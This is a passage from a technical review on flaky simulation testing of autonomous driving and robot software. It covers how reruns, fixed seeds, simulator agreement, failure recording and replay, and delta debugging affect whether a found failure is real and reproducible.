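All these figures assume that reruns are independent, but evidence from ordinary software casts doubt on this. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together. An overloaded computer could similarly cause a batch of simulations to fail together, so spreading reruns over different times and loads is better than starting them all at once.

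A reproduction rate may also hold only for one machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky, using different hardware. Only 62 gave varying results, while 61 passed every time, in up to 100 runs each. If a colleague can't reproduce a failure, the original report may still have been correct.

### Why a search collects chance failures

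Random testing finds chance failures in proportion to how often they occur. A search overrepresents them because it keeps the most extreme result from thousands of runs.

Suppose the search for the most likely failure gives a bonus of 10 for a collision and uses the faulty sensor from before. The two-step collision has a total reward of 5.84. A run of three "stay" disturbances normally ends safely, but if the sensor falsely reports a collision at the last step, the run's total reward is 3 × ln(3/4) + 10 = 9.14. The false collision gets a higher reward because it required no unlikely disturbance.

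Uneventful runs make up 27/64 of all random runs, and the sensor falsely reports a collision in 1% of them. A search of 1,000 random runs therefore has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of these false collisions. The search would return that run as the most likely failure, even though 99% of its replays would pass.

The same thing happens to miss distances. If a car's distance from the nearest obstacle averages 2 metres in each of 1,000 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between repeats, and each scenario is run once, the smallest distance would typically be about 0.4 metres. The scenario that produced it is no more dangerous than the others, even though the run looks like a near miss, and reruns would average 2 metres.

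The remedy is to rerun a candidate before it replaces the best result so far. If the program requires a collision in two further runs, a false candidate passes once in 10,000 times, while a real one passes 81% of the time. This adds little computation because few runs become candidates. The tester should also exclude the original run when estimating the reproduction rate, since the search selected it because it failed.

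### How often verdicts changed in five driving set-ups

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much repeated runs differ and how this affects a search. They used the simulator CARLA with three driving systems: its built-in autopilot; Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller; and Transfuser, a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. They also used the simulator BeamNG with its built-in driver, both in a small town with other vehicles and alone on a single-lane road.

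They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, or 100 for the slower Transfuser, and ran every test ten times. Each requirement had a numerical measure, similar to a miss distance, and a threshold for failure. In the town set-ups, the car had to stay in its lane, keep away from other vehicles, keep away from fixed objects and reach its destination. For the ten values $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of one measure, they defined two kinds of flakiness:

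- Soft flakiness is the largest value minus the smallest.
- Hard flakiness means that some values pass the threshold and others fail it, so the verdict changes.

The ranges in the table cover the different requirements. A variation counts as "noticeable" if it is more than 5% of the largest variation that any test in the set-up showed for the same requirement.

| Set-up | Tests whose verdict changed | Tests with noticeable variation |
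|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 4–16% | 4–65% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0–6% | 4–23% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 0–40% | 4–98% |
| BeamNG, town | 23–74% | 46–68% |
| BeamNG, single-lane road | 1% | 13% |

The two BeamNG set-ups had the same simulator and driver, so the richer scene probably accounts for most of the difference between them. The comparison between BeamNG and CARLA is weaker because the researchers fixed CARLA's seeds, traffic lights and vehicle models, but could not control the lights or the models of other vehicles in BeamNG. Some of BeamNG's variation may therefore be ordinary, uncontrolled randomness.

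A large variation doesn't necessarily change the verdict. Transfuser's final distance from its destination varied noticeably in 98 of 100 tests, but all of them kept the same verdict. A small variation can change the verdict when the result is close to the threshold. For distance from other vehicles in BeamNG's town, 744 tests changed their verdict but only 462 varied noticeably, so at least 282 must have changed because of a small variation.

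To see how this variation affects a search, Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with a version that ran each test ten times and kept the worst value. With ten runs, the number of Pylot tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66. In BeamNG's town, the number of tests in which the car failed to reach the destination rose from 129 to 227. The worst values found were also significantly worse for every requirement. These results show how much a failure count depends on the number of reruns, but they don't prove that the ten-run version searches better, because it used ten times as much simulation.

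The counts reported for CARLA's autopilot are hard to accept. The car reportedly came too close to another vehicle in 645 tests when each test was run ten times, but in none when each was run once. Yet the verdict on this requirement changed between runs in only 66 of the 1,000 tests, so most of the 645 should also have failed in a single run.

Amini and colleagues argue that flakiness affects the absolute numbers in earlier studies but not the comparisons between search methods. This seems too generous if one method concentrates on scenarios near the threshold, where verdicts change most easily.

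### Spotting an unstable test from one run

Ten runs of 1,000 Pylot tests, at 5.6 minutes each, take about 39 days of computing. Amini and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict soft flakiness from a test's settings and the results of a single run. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that the classifier flags.

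| Set-up | Classifier, one run | Simple comparison of two runs | Calling every test flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 85% | 54% | At least 78% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 82% | 61% | At most 59% |
| BeamNG, town | 96% | 83% | At least 81% |

The last column is calculated from the numbers of flaky tests and gives a baseline for judging the scores. With CARLA's autopilot, so many tests were flaky that a program could score 78% or more by labelling every test flaky. The result for Pylot is more impressive, because most of its tests were stable.

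The classifiers can reduce the number of reruns. When Amini and colleagues used them to decide whether to run a test again, the Pylot search needed 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000. It found worse values than a search that ran each test once, though not as bad as those from a search that ran every test ten times. But training a classifier meant running 1,000 tests ten times each, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for every pairing of simulator and driving system, so the method is worthwhile only for a set-up that will stay in use for a long time.

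### Worst result, average or quantile

A tester who has ten results for a scenario still has to turn them into one verdict. The table shows how three rules treat a safe scenario with a 1% rate of false collisions and a real failure that recurs in 20% of runs:

| Rule for ten runs | Safe scenario counted as a failure | Real failure counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run fails (the worst result) | 9.6% | 89% |
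| At least two runs fail (the second-worst result) | 0.4% | 62% |
| At least five runs fail | Almost never | 3% |

Taking the worst result is sensible when the variation could also occur in the real system, as with the elevator dispatcher. But the verdict gets harsher with every added rerun, so the tester has to state the number of reruns. Using a quantile instead, such as the second-worst result of ten, removes most false alarms but misses more real failures.

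The mean is a poor measure for judging rare failures. If a car collides once and passes at 2 metres nine times, its mean miss distance is 1.8 metres. A scenario in which the car always passes at 0.3 metres would look more dangerous by this measure, although it never ends in a collision. The mean is better suited to guiding a search, where one unusual run should not determine the next step.

Rerunning only the runs that failed saves a lot of computation. With the faulty sensor, about 45 of 1,000 runs report a collision, so ten reruns of each take about 450 runs instead of the 10,000 needed to rerun everything. But a real failure goes undetected if it happened not to occur in the first run. Rerunning near misses as well reduces that risk.

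### Discarding unstable scenarios

Some researchers remove flaky tests. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) trained programs to predict which lane-keeping tests would fail, so that testers could skip the rest. According to Amini and colleagues, Birchler and Khatiri's team excluded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. This probably did little harm, because so few tests were flaky and the roads had no other traffic.

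In a richer scene, discarding flaky scenarios could remove the most important cases, because verdicts change most easily when the miss distance is small. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at an average distance of 3 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres between repeats. Then 27% of runs end in a collision, and a tester who discards flaky scenarios throws out this dangerous one.

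Amini and colleagues also watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests to check whether the differing runs made sense. Only one test showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing beneath the car. In 11 the vehicles behaved erratically, for example by turning in circles, and the other 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes. The researchers would exclude only the impossible case. It seems best to list unstable scenarios separately, each with its failure count and number of runs, and to delete one only after finding a simulator defect that explains why its runs differ.

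### Requiring two simulators to agree

Running the same test in a second simulator is another check. If a car leaves the road in two simulators built on different physics, the failure is less likely to come from a defect in either. Reruns in one simulator can't provide this evidence because they repeat its defects. For example, if the simulated car steers less sharply than it should, it will leave the road on every rerun.

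Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, called such a pair of simulators "digital siblings". They generated roads in BeamNG and in a simulator from the education company Udacity, then ran each set of roads in the other simulator. They grouped the roads by the number and sharpness of their bends, and multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities for each group. If a group has no failures in one simulator, its combined probability is zero.

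They compared the results with a virtual copy of a real 1:16 scale electric car. In four of six cases, the combined figure correlated better with the copy's failures than either simulator did alone. In one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in Udacity's simulator but not in BeamNG, and the combination correctly predicted no failure in the copy. In another case, however, the combined figure correlated less well than either simulator alone.

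In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared simulators during the search for failures. Their program ran each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both gave similarly bad results. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The test was stricter for single-simulator failures, which had to recur in two other simulators.

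"Valid" here means the simulators agree, and none of the failures was confirmed on a physical car. The choice of simulators also mattered a lot. The pair that reached 99% with one driving network reached only about 25% with another.

The main objection to requiring agreement between simulators is that it may discard true failures that only one of them can represent. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It paired fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones. For one of its two driving systems, the simple simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles, while the detailed one made the software find them with simulated lidar. A failure caused by misreading the lidar can't occur in the simple simulator, so a rule that required agreement would always discard it.

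The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of these were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of simulator reported more of the disputed failures. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of those from a pedestrian test and 16% of those from a motorway test failed in the detailed one. In a test where another car cuts in, six searches in the simple simulator found no failure that the detailed one confirmed, while searches in the detailed simulator found 129 on average.

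The objection is weaker when the two simulators are similarly detailed, but it still applies. The 2025 study also trained a classifier to skip roads on which its simulators would probably disagree. On a map of road shapes, those roads lay between the ones that passed and the ones that failed, so skipping them has the same drawback as discarding flaky scenarios.

*SimFusion* describes a program that predicts whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. The program uses the fast one if they probably will, and otherwise uses the detailed one. In the same search time, it found 156 confirmed failures on average, compared with 74 for the detailed simulator alone. A tester working by hand can also treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Rerunning a failure in the original simulator shows whether it happened by chance. If it recurs there but not in a second simulator,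 the tester should check whether the second one models the cause at all before calling the failure a false alarm.

### Can fixed seeds hide failures?

Fixing the seeds makes runs repeatable, but a controller that passes on a known set of seeds may fail on others. Suppose a team tests every version of its controller on the same 20 seeds of the gap example. A controller with the original failure probability of 3.9% has a 45% chance of passing all 20. If the team tries ten versions, all equally bad but failing on different seeds, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one passes every seed. The team would naturally keep that version, selecting a chance pass just as the search selected a chance failure.

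A small range of seeds can also make a failure impossible to find, as with Isaac Lab's default seeds. In the motorway test for *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues used a seed between 0 and 99 to control how the other vehicles behave, so each combination of the other settings allows only 100 versions of that behaviour.

The objection to using fixed seeds as evidence of safety is correct, but it is no reason to leave seeds unrecorded. A tester needs two sets of seeds. Rerunning the known seeds, including every one that has produced a failure, shows whether old failures have returned. Running new seeds, drawn at random for each version and recorded before the run, shows how often the controller fails in general. If $n$ new seeds produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$, so claiming a probability below 1% takes about 300 new seeds.

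Once engineers have used a new seed's result to change the controller, that seed belongs with the known seeds, and the next estimate of the failure probability needs newly drawn seeds.

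## Recording, replaying and shortening a failure

A tester who has found a failure and measured how often it recurs usually has to hand it to someone else, perhaps an engineer working a few months later on a different computer and a newer version of the software. Whether the engineer can see the failure depends on what the tester saved.

### What to save

A failure record must contain everything needed to start the same run and enough data from the original run to check that the replay matches it.

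| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Initial state, including the controller's memory | An object tracker starts empty and takes several steps to notice a pedestrian it was already following |
| Seeds, or the disturbances themselves | The replay has different wind, sensor noise and traffic |
| Versions of the simulator, system under test, libraries and map | A new map moves a lane edge by 20 centimetres, and a lane departure becomes a pass |
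| Settings | A different time step changes how many disturbances the simulator draws |
| Hardware and load, where they affect the run | A planner with a real-time limit finds a different manoeuvre on a faster machine |
| The full path, with observations and actions | Nobody can tell whether the replay is the same run or just another collision |
| The failure rule, with its thresholds and code | Two people reach different verdicts on the same path |

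*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SimuGuard, a tool that replays simulated robot tests so that every bit of the result matches. To do this, the researchers had to save more than the seed and the motor commands. In one benchmark, code outside the physics engine set the position of a door between steps. In another, such code changed the starting guess that the engine uses to calculate contact forces. A third benchmark's success check used the commanded gripper opening, which doesn't appear in the physics.

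SimuGuard always replays a failure from the first step instead of restarting from a state saved shortly before it. Zhou and colleagues chose this because, in the physics engine PhysX, runs restored from a saved state drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres once objects were touching.

In some set-ups, recording all the settings is not enough to reproduce a failure. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 repeats of a driving simulation with identical settings and no sensor noise. The results still varied, because the software modules did not wait for one another and the program that calculated the control commands was not deterministic. A record from such a set-up should also state how many times the tester reran the simulation and how often the failure recurred.

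### Seeds or disturbances

Seeds take up almost no space. A 50-step run with one 32-bit seed per step needs 200 bytes of seeds. But the seeds no longer reproduce the run once the code draws random numbers in a different order.

Suppose the record of the two-step collision in the gap example holds seeds 9 and 6, one for each step. A developer then adds a pedestrian whose random number is drawn before the gap's at every step. The gap now gets each seed's second output, 3 and then 8, so it stays at 2 and no collision occurs. If the record holds the disturbances "shrink, shrink" instead of the seeds, the gap still closes in two steps.

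A simulator can replay disturbances only if it accepts them as inputs, which the seed-action simulator of Lee and colleagues does not. Changes to the simulator can also make recorded disturbances invalid. For example, if someone renumbers the pedestrians, "pedestrian 2 speeds up" will refer to the wrong one.

It is best to save both the seeds and the disturbances. If the old seeds no longer produce the saved disturbances, the tester knows that the random numbers have changed and does not mistake the absence of a collision for a fix.

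### Recorded messages and the planner

Neither seeds nor disturbances control when one software module receives a message from another. This timing matters in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Its modules locate the car, detect obstacles, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. Each module publishes its results as messages, and the others use the latest ones they have received. Because delivery times vary, the planner may combine a new prediction with an older position of the car in one run but not in the next. It may then choose a different path.

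Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, got around this by testing the planner alone. Apollo's planner is deterministic, so it always produces the same plan from the same sequence of inputs. Their tool, DeFT, records the messages during a full simulation and works out afterwards which ones the planner used. It has to infer this, because the planner publishes only the finished plan:

1. For each plan, DeFT discards messages that came after the plan and messages of types that the planner doesn't receive.
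2. It picks a time at which the planner could have collected its inputs. The time has to fall between the message that triggered the planner and the publication of the plan, and DeFT draws it at random from that interval.
3. It chooses one earlier message of each type: the route, the car's position, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of obstacles. Newer messages get a higher probability, but an older one remains possible because of delivery delays.
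4. It never chooses a message older than the one of the same type that it chose for the previous plan.
5. It runs the planner on all the reconstructed inputs in order, so that the planner's memory builds up as it did originally, and compares each plan with the original one.

The comparison uses the distance

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left[(x_i - x'_i)^2 + (y_i - y'_i)^2\right]}$$

between points that the two plans reach at the same times. Since $D$ grows with the number of points, two plans with 100 points that are each 1 centimetre apart have a distance of 10 centimetres.

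DeFT reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 plans exactly, or 97%. Rerunning the full simulation reproduced only 1,116 exactly on average, or 0.5%. Exact equality is a harsh standard for a full rerun. With a tolerance of 7 metres, DeFT reproduced 99% of plans and the full rerun 72%.

Huai and colleagues took 6,158 scenarios from eight existing scenario generators. In the first run, 658 of them ended in a collision. They then reran each scenario nine times:

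| | Full simulation: collision recurred | Planner tests: faulty plan recurred |
|---|---|---|
| In a single rerun | 564 to 598 of 658 (86–91%) | 658 of 658 |
| In all nine reruns | 471 of 658 (72%) | 658 of 658 |

Most of the collisions (72%) recurred in all nine reruns, whereas only about 32% would have if every collision had had the same 88% chance of recurring. The other 187 collisions caused all the variation, and each rerun reproduced between 93 and 127 of them. In one of these scenarios, the car turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a vehicle that had been waiting at a traffic light. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

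The planner tests also reproduced failures faster, taking 15 to 79 seconds on average, compared with 57 to 334 seconds for full simulations, depending on the generator. This saved 44% to 78% of the time, but the figures seem to leave out the time DeFT needs to reconstruct the inputs. Adding the average reconstruction times reduces the saving to roughly 19% to 71% for the seven generators with published figures. DeFT reconstructs the inputs only once per failure, so this extra time matters less as the number of replays grows.

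DeFT does the reconstruction after the run to avoid slowing the planner. When Huai and colleagues made the planner save its own inputs, each plan took about 50 milliseconds longer, a 23% slowdown. In a real-time simulation, such a delay can change the behaviour that the tester wants to record. SimuGuard also slows its simulations, but the simulated world waits for it, and all 59 object trajectories checked were identical with and without the recording.

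### What a planner test cannot show

A DeFT test fails if the planner again produces a plan that would lead to the recorded violation if the car followed it. The test does not simulate a collision. When a new version of the planner no longer produces that plan, Huai and colleagues conclude that the new version would avoid the same violation under identical conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because a car following the new plan could hit the same obstacle at a slightly different point or swerve into another vehicle.

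Only a new full simulation can show whether the new plan is safe, because the later recorded messages do not react to it. If the old planner steered left and the new one brakes, the next recorded message still puts the car in the left lane, where the new planner would never have taken it. From then on, the test gives the planner inconsistent inputs.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper about systems in which several language models work together, describes a replay method that returns a recorded answer only after checking that the request has the same content and comes at the same point in the run as the original. A similar check in a simulated driving test would stop the replay at the first plan that differed from the recording.

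Planner tests also cover only the planner. If the car hits a pedestrian because the camera software missed her, repairing that software will not change the test result, since the recorded messages still leave her out. The method also requires a deterministic planner. Developers of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system, confirmed that their planners are deterministic. In Autoware's own test scenarios, the median distance between the original and reproduced plans was zero with DeFT and 0.3 to 0.9 metres with full reruns, but many of those scenarios involved little more than driving straight ahead.

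### Finding out whether the simulator caused the failure

A record of the robot's actions lets a tester change the simulator while keeping the robot's behaviour constant. Zhou and colleagues used one to investigate a test in which a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

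The researchers replayed the recorded motor commands with one change, a limit on how fast the physics engine could push overlapping objects apart. They switched it on 0.1 seconds before the can took off. The replay was identical to the original up to that moment, so the limit caused any later difference. The robot's control program had failed this task 23 times in 90 attempts, and 21 of those failures involved such an ejection. With the limit, 18 of them became successes. The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision detection, which made the engine report an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching.

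This test works only if the commands stay fixed. If the control program chooses new actions in a new run, the two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the physics, even with the same seed.

### Replaying a failure after a repair

After an engineer changes the system under test, the new run diverges from the old one at the first step where the new system acts differently. If the new run ends safely, the change may have prevented the failure, or the new system may have faced an easier scenario.

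In one version of the gap example, outputs 0 to 3 make a pedestrian step forward when the gap is 1, but only outputs 0 and 1 do so at any other gap. In a recorded collision, seed 9 gave output 0 at the first step, and seed 0 gave output 3 at the second. An engineer then makes the controller brake harder at the first step, which adds one cell to the gap.

| Controller | What the tester replays | Gap |
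|---|---|---|
| Old | Seeds 9 and 0 | 2, 1, 0 (collision) |
| New | Seeds 9 and 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| New | The disturbances "shrink, shrink" | 2, 2, 1 |

With the old seeds, the pedestrian doesn't step forward a second time, because the vehicle is now farther away. Replaying the old disturbances makes the pedestrian step forward again, and the gap falls to 1.

Neither replay is finished, because the horizon is 3 steps and the record stops at step 2, where the original run ended. A gap of 2 cannot close in the remaining step, but a gap of 1 has a 25% chance of closing. A tester who stopped at the end of the record would report a pass in both cases. The tester has to continue the replay to the horizon with new random disturbances and repeat that last part several times.

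Replaying the saved disturbances makes the comparison stricter but can make it unrealistic. A driver who braked to let the old car merge will brake again, even if the new car has stayed in its lane. Replaying from the seed lets other road users react to the new behaviour, which is more natural but may be easier, so it makes sense to run both.

Three checks help to tell a repair from a change of scenario. The first is to replay the record with the old controller in the current simulator. If the old controller no longer fails there, a pass by the new one does not show that the failure was repaired.

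The next check is to compare the old and new runs up to their first difference. If the controllers received identical observations and then acted differently, the repair caused the runs to diverge. If an observation differs first, something else caused the divergence, perhaps a shift in the sequence of random numbers.

Finally, the tester can keep the recorded disturbances up to the step where the controllers diverge, draw the rest at random, and run both controllers many times. In the example, the tester keeps the first "shrink" and draws the other two disturbances. The old controller then collides in 13/32 of runs (41%) and the new one in 1/32 (3%). In twenty runs of each, the old controller would collide about eight times and the new one once or not at all. If the engineer had changed only the order of the random draws, both versions would collide in 41% of these runs.

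This comparison covers only the situation around one failure. To measure how often the new controller fails in general, the tester still has to run it from the first step with new seeds. In this version of the example, the failure probability falls from 19/256 (7.4%) to 1/256 (0.4%).

### Removing what the failure does not need

A recorded failure usually contains many events that have nothing to do with it. Delta debugging removes them automatically by leaving out parts of the input and rerunning the test to see whether the failure remains. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) applied it to a recorded session of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser. After 82 test runs over 21 minutes, three actions remained: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it.

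The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the input into two parts and run each part alone. If one of them causes the failure, keep it and start again.
2. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and run the rest. If the failure remains, discard the part that was missing.
3. If neither step helps, divide the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when each part is a single element and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

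Hildebrandt and Zeller call the result 1-minimal. A smaller failing input may still exist, because the algorithm doesn't try every way of leaving out several elements at once. For an input with $n$ elements, it needs about $2\log_2 n$ tests at best and $n^2 + 3n$ at most. For 95 actions, that is between about 13 and 9,310 tests. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents a later version that can also isolate the difference between a failing test and a passing one. This would suit a tester who has a collision and a near miss with almost the same disturbances.

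In a simulated run, it is usually better to replace a disturbance with an ordinary one than to cut out its whole step, which would shift everything after it. Suppose a collision in the gap example, with a horizon of 10 steps, has the disturbances stay, grow, shrink, stay, shrink, stay, stay, shrink. Four of the eight are not "stay", and delta debugging needs four runs to halve that number:

| Run | Disturbances kept (all others become "stay") | Smallest gap |
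|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grow at step 2, shrink at step 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Shrink at steps 5 and 8 | 0 (collision) |
| 3 | Shrink at step 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Shrink at step 8 | 1 |

The simplified path is also 36 times more probable than the original, because two disturbances, each with probability 1/8, were replaced by "stay", which has probability 3/4. Delta debugging can therefore simplify the failures found by a search for likely failures, for instance by removing the irrelevant sensor errors that the tree search left in the crosswalk test. The tester needs the disturbances themselves or one seed per step, because a single seed for the whole run has no parts to remove.

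### Shortening a failure that does not always recur

Delta debugging, as Hildebrandt and Zeller describe it, runs each candidate once and accepts or rejects it on that result. If runs vary, the algorithm can reject good reductions and accept bad ones. For example, if the original failure recurs in 80% of runs, the algorithm wrongly rejects one in five good reductions and has only an 11% chance of accepting ten good ones in a row.

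Wrongly accepting a bad reduction is worse, because the algorithm discards something necessary for the failure and every later step starts from the resulting input. If inputs that lack a necessary event still fail 10% of the time for other reasons, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 such candidates is 88%.

Valle and colleagues replace the single run with a statistical comparison. They rerun the original test, group the failures by similarity and keep the most common group, since the same input can cause several different failures. They cut everything after the failure and then remove the first half of what is left. They run this candidate 30 times and use Fisher's exact test to check whether the failure occurs about as often as before, and the Mann-Whitney test to check whether it has similar characteristics. If both hold, they cut further; otherwise, they put part of the input back.

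Unlike the original algorithm, the method only looks for a later starting point, so it doesn't remove irrelevant events from the middle of a run. Its decision rule is fairly lenient. A candidate can pass the first test if the odds ratio is below 1.68, so the failure rate could drop from 80% to just over 70%. The second test treats finding no significant difference as evidence that the failures are the same, but with few failures to compare, it could easily miss a real difference.

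Running 12 candidates 30 times each takes 360 simulations. A faster version runs each candidate once and moves on if the failure looks typical of the original group. It runs 30 repeats only when a candidate seems to pass, and goes back to an earlier candidate if necessary. It also checks the final result with 30 runs, so 12 candidates would need about 42 simulations in the best case.

Valle and colleagues tried both versions on the elevator dispatcher whose randomized search makes its decisions vary, and on the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot. The elevator tests used real passenger data from two buildings, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers a day. The rover steered by camera around three simulated tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, and leaving the track counted as a failure. The researchers ran each version ten times on each test.

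| | Elevators, 6 tests | Rover, 3 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Faster version had a lower median computing time | 6 (significant in 2) | 3 (significant in 1) |
| Faster version shortened the input more | 6 (significant in 3) | 3 (significant in 2) |
| Median reproduction rate after shortening, faster version | 100% in at least 3 tests | 100% on two tracks, over 80% on the third |

The faster version helped most when the failure came late in a long run. A third version starts its search from moments when all the elevators were standing still in every repeat. It gave significantly shorter inputs in one of the six elevator tests, but took 43 minutes longer on average in another, and made no significant difference for the rover.

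In every test, the shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the original inputs did. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variation has more chances to divert a long run from the failure. For example, if each step has a 0.1% chance of sending the run off course, a run of 1,000 steps stays on course 37% of the time and a run of 100 steps 90% of the time.

A shortened test can reproduce a failure more often even if the failure is no more likely in use. The shortened rover test starts the robot a short distance before the point where it left the track, so the reproduction rate excludes runs in which the robot would not have got that far.

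The new starting state also needs checking. Valle and colleagues restart the rover from a recorded position and heading. If a replay leaves out the rover's speed or its software's memory, the test may begin in a state the rover could never have reached. An engineer can debug with a shortened test, but should keep the full run as evidence that the failure can happen.

When a search has produced many failures, several may shorten to the same events, and grouping them saves a reviewer from replaying the same fault repeatedly. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, groups collisions by the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last few steps. Two cases of a car cutting in can still look different because of a small sideways offset, so *Dynasto* also labels events during the run.

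### A replay protocol

A reviewer who receives a failure report can work through these steps:

1. Check that the record is complete. Install the listed versions, on the same type of machine if possible, and load a fresh simulator.
2. Apply the stated failure rule to the saved path before running anything. If the path doesn't meet the rule, the report is wrong.
3. Choose the number of reruns in advance, based on the reported reproduction rate.
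4. Run the replay and compare each run with the saved path. Note the first difference and whether the same failure follows.
5. Look for signs of a simulator fault, such as a sudden jump in speed. If there are any, replay the recorded actions with the suspect setting changed.
6. Recalculate the probability of the path, and check that the disturbances lie within the range that the test allows.
7. If the report contains a shortened test, check that its starting state lies on the full path and that it ends in the same kind of failure.
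8. If the report claims a repair, run the old version as well, continue past the end of the record to the horizon, and compare both versions with new disturbances from the step where they part.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every rerun matches the saved path and ends in the failure | Accept |
| Runs differ, but the same failure recurs about as often as reported | Accept as an intermittent failure, with the measured rate |
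| The planner test reproduces the bad plan, but full simulations show no collision | Accept as a planner fault and leave the collision unconfirmed |
| The failure does not recur in the planned number of reruns | Return the report and ask about hardware, load and missing inputs |
| The saved path does not meet the failure rule, or the failure disappears once the reviewer corrects a simulator defect | Reject |
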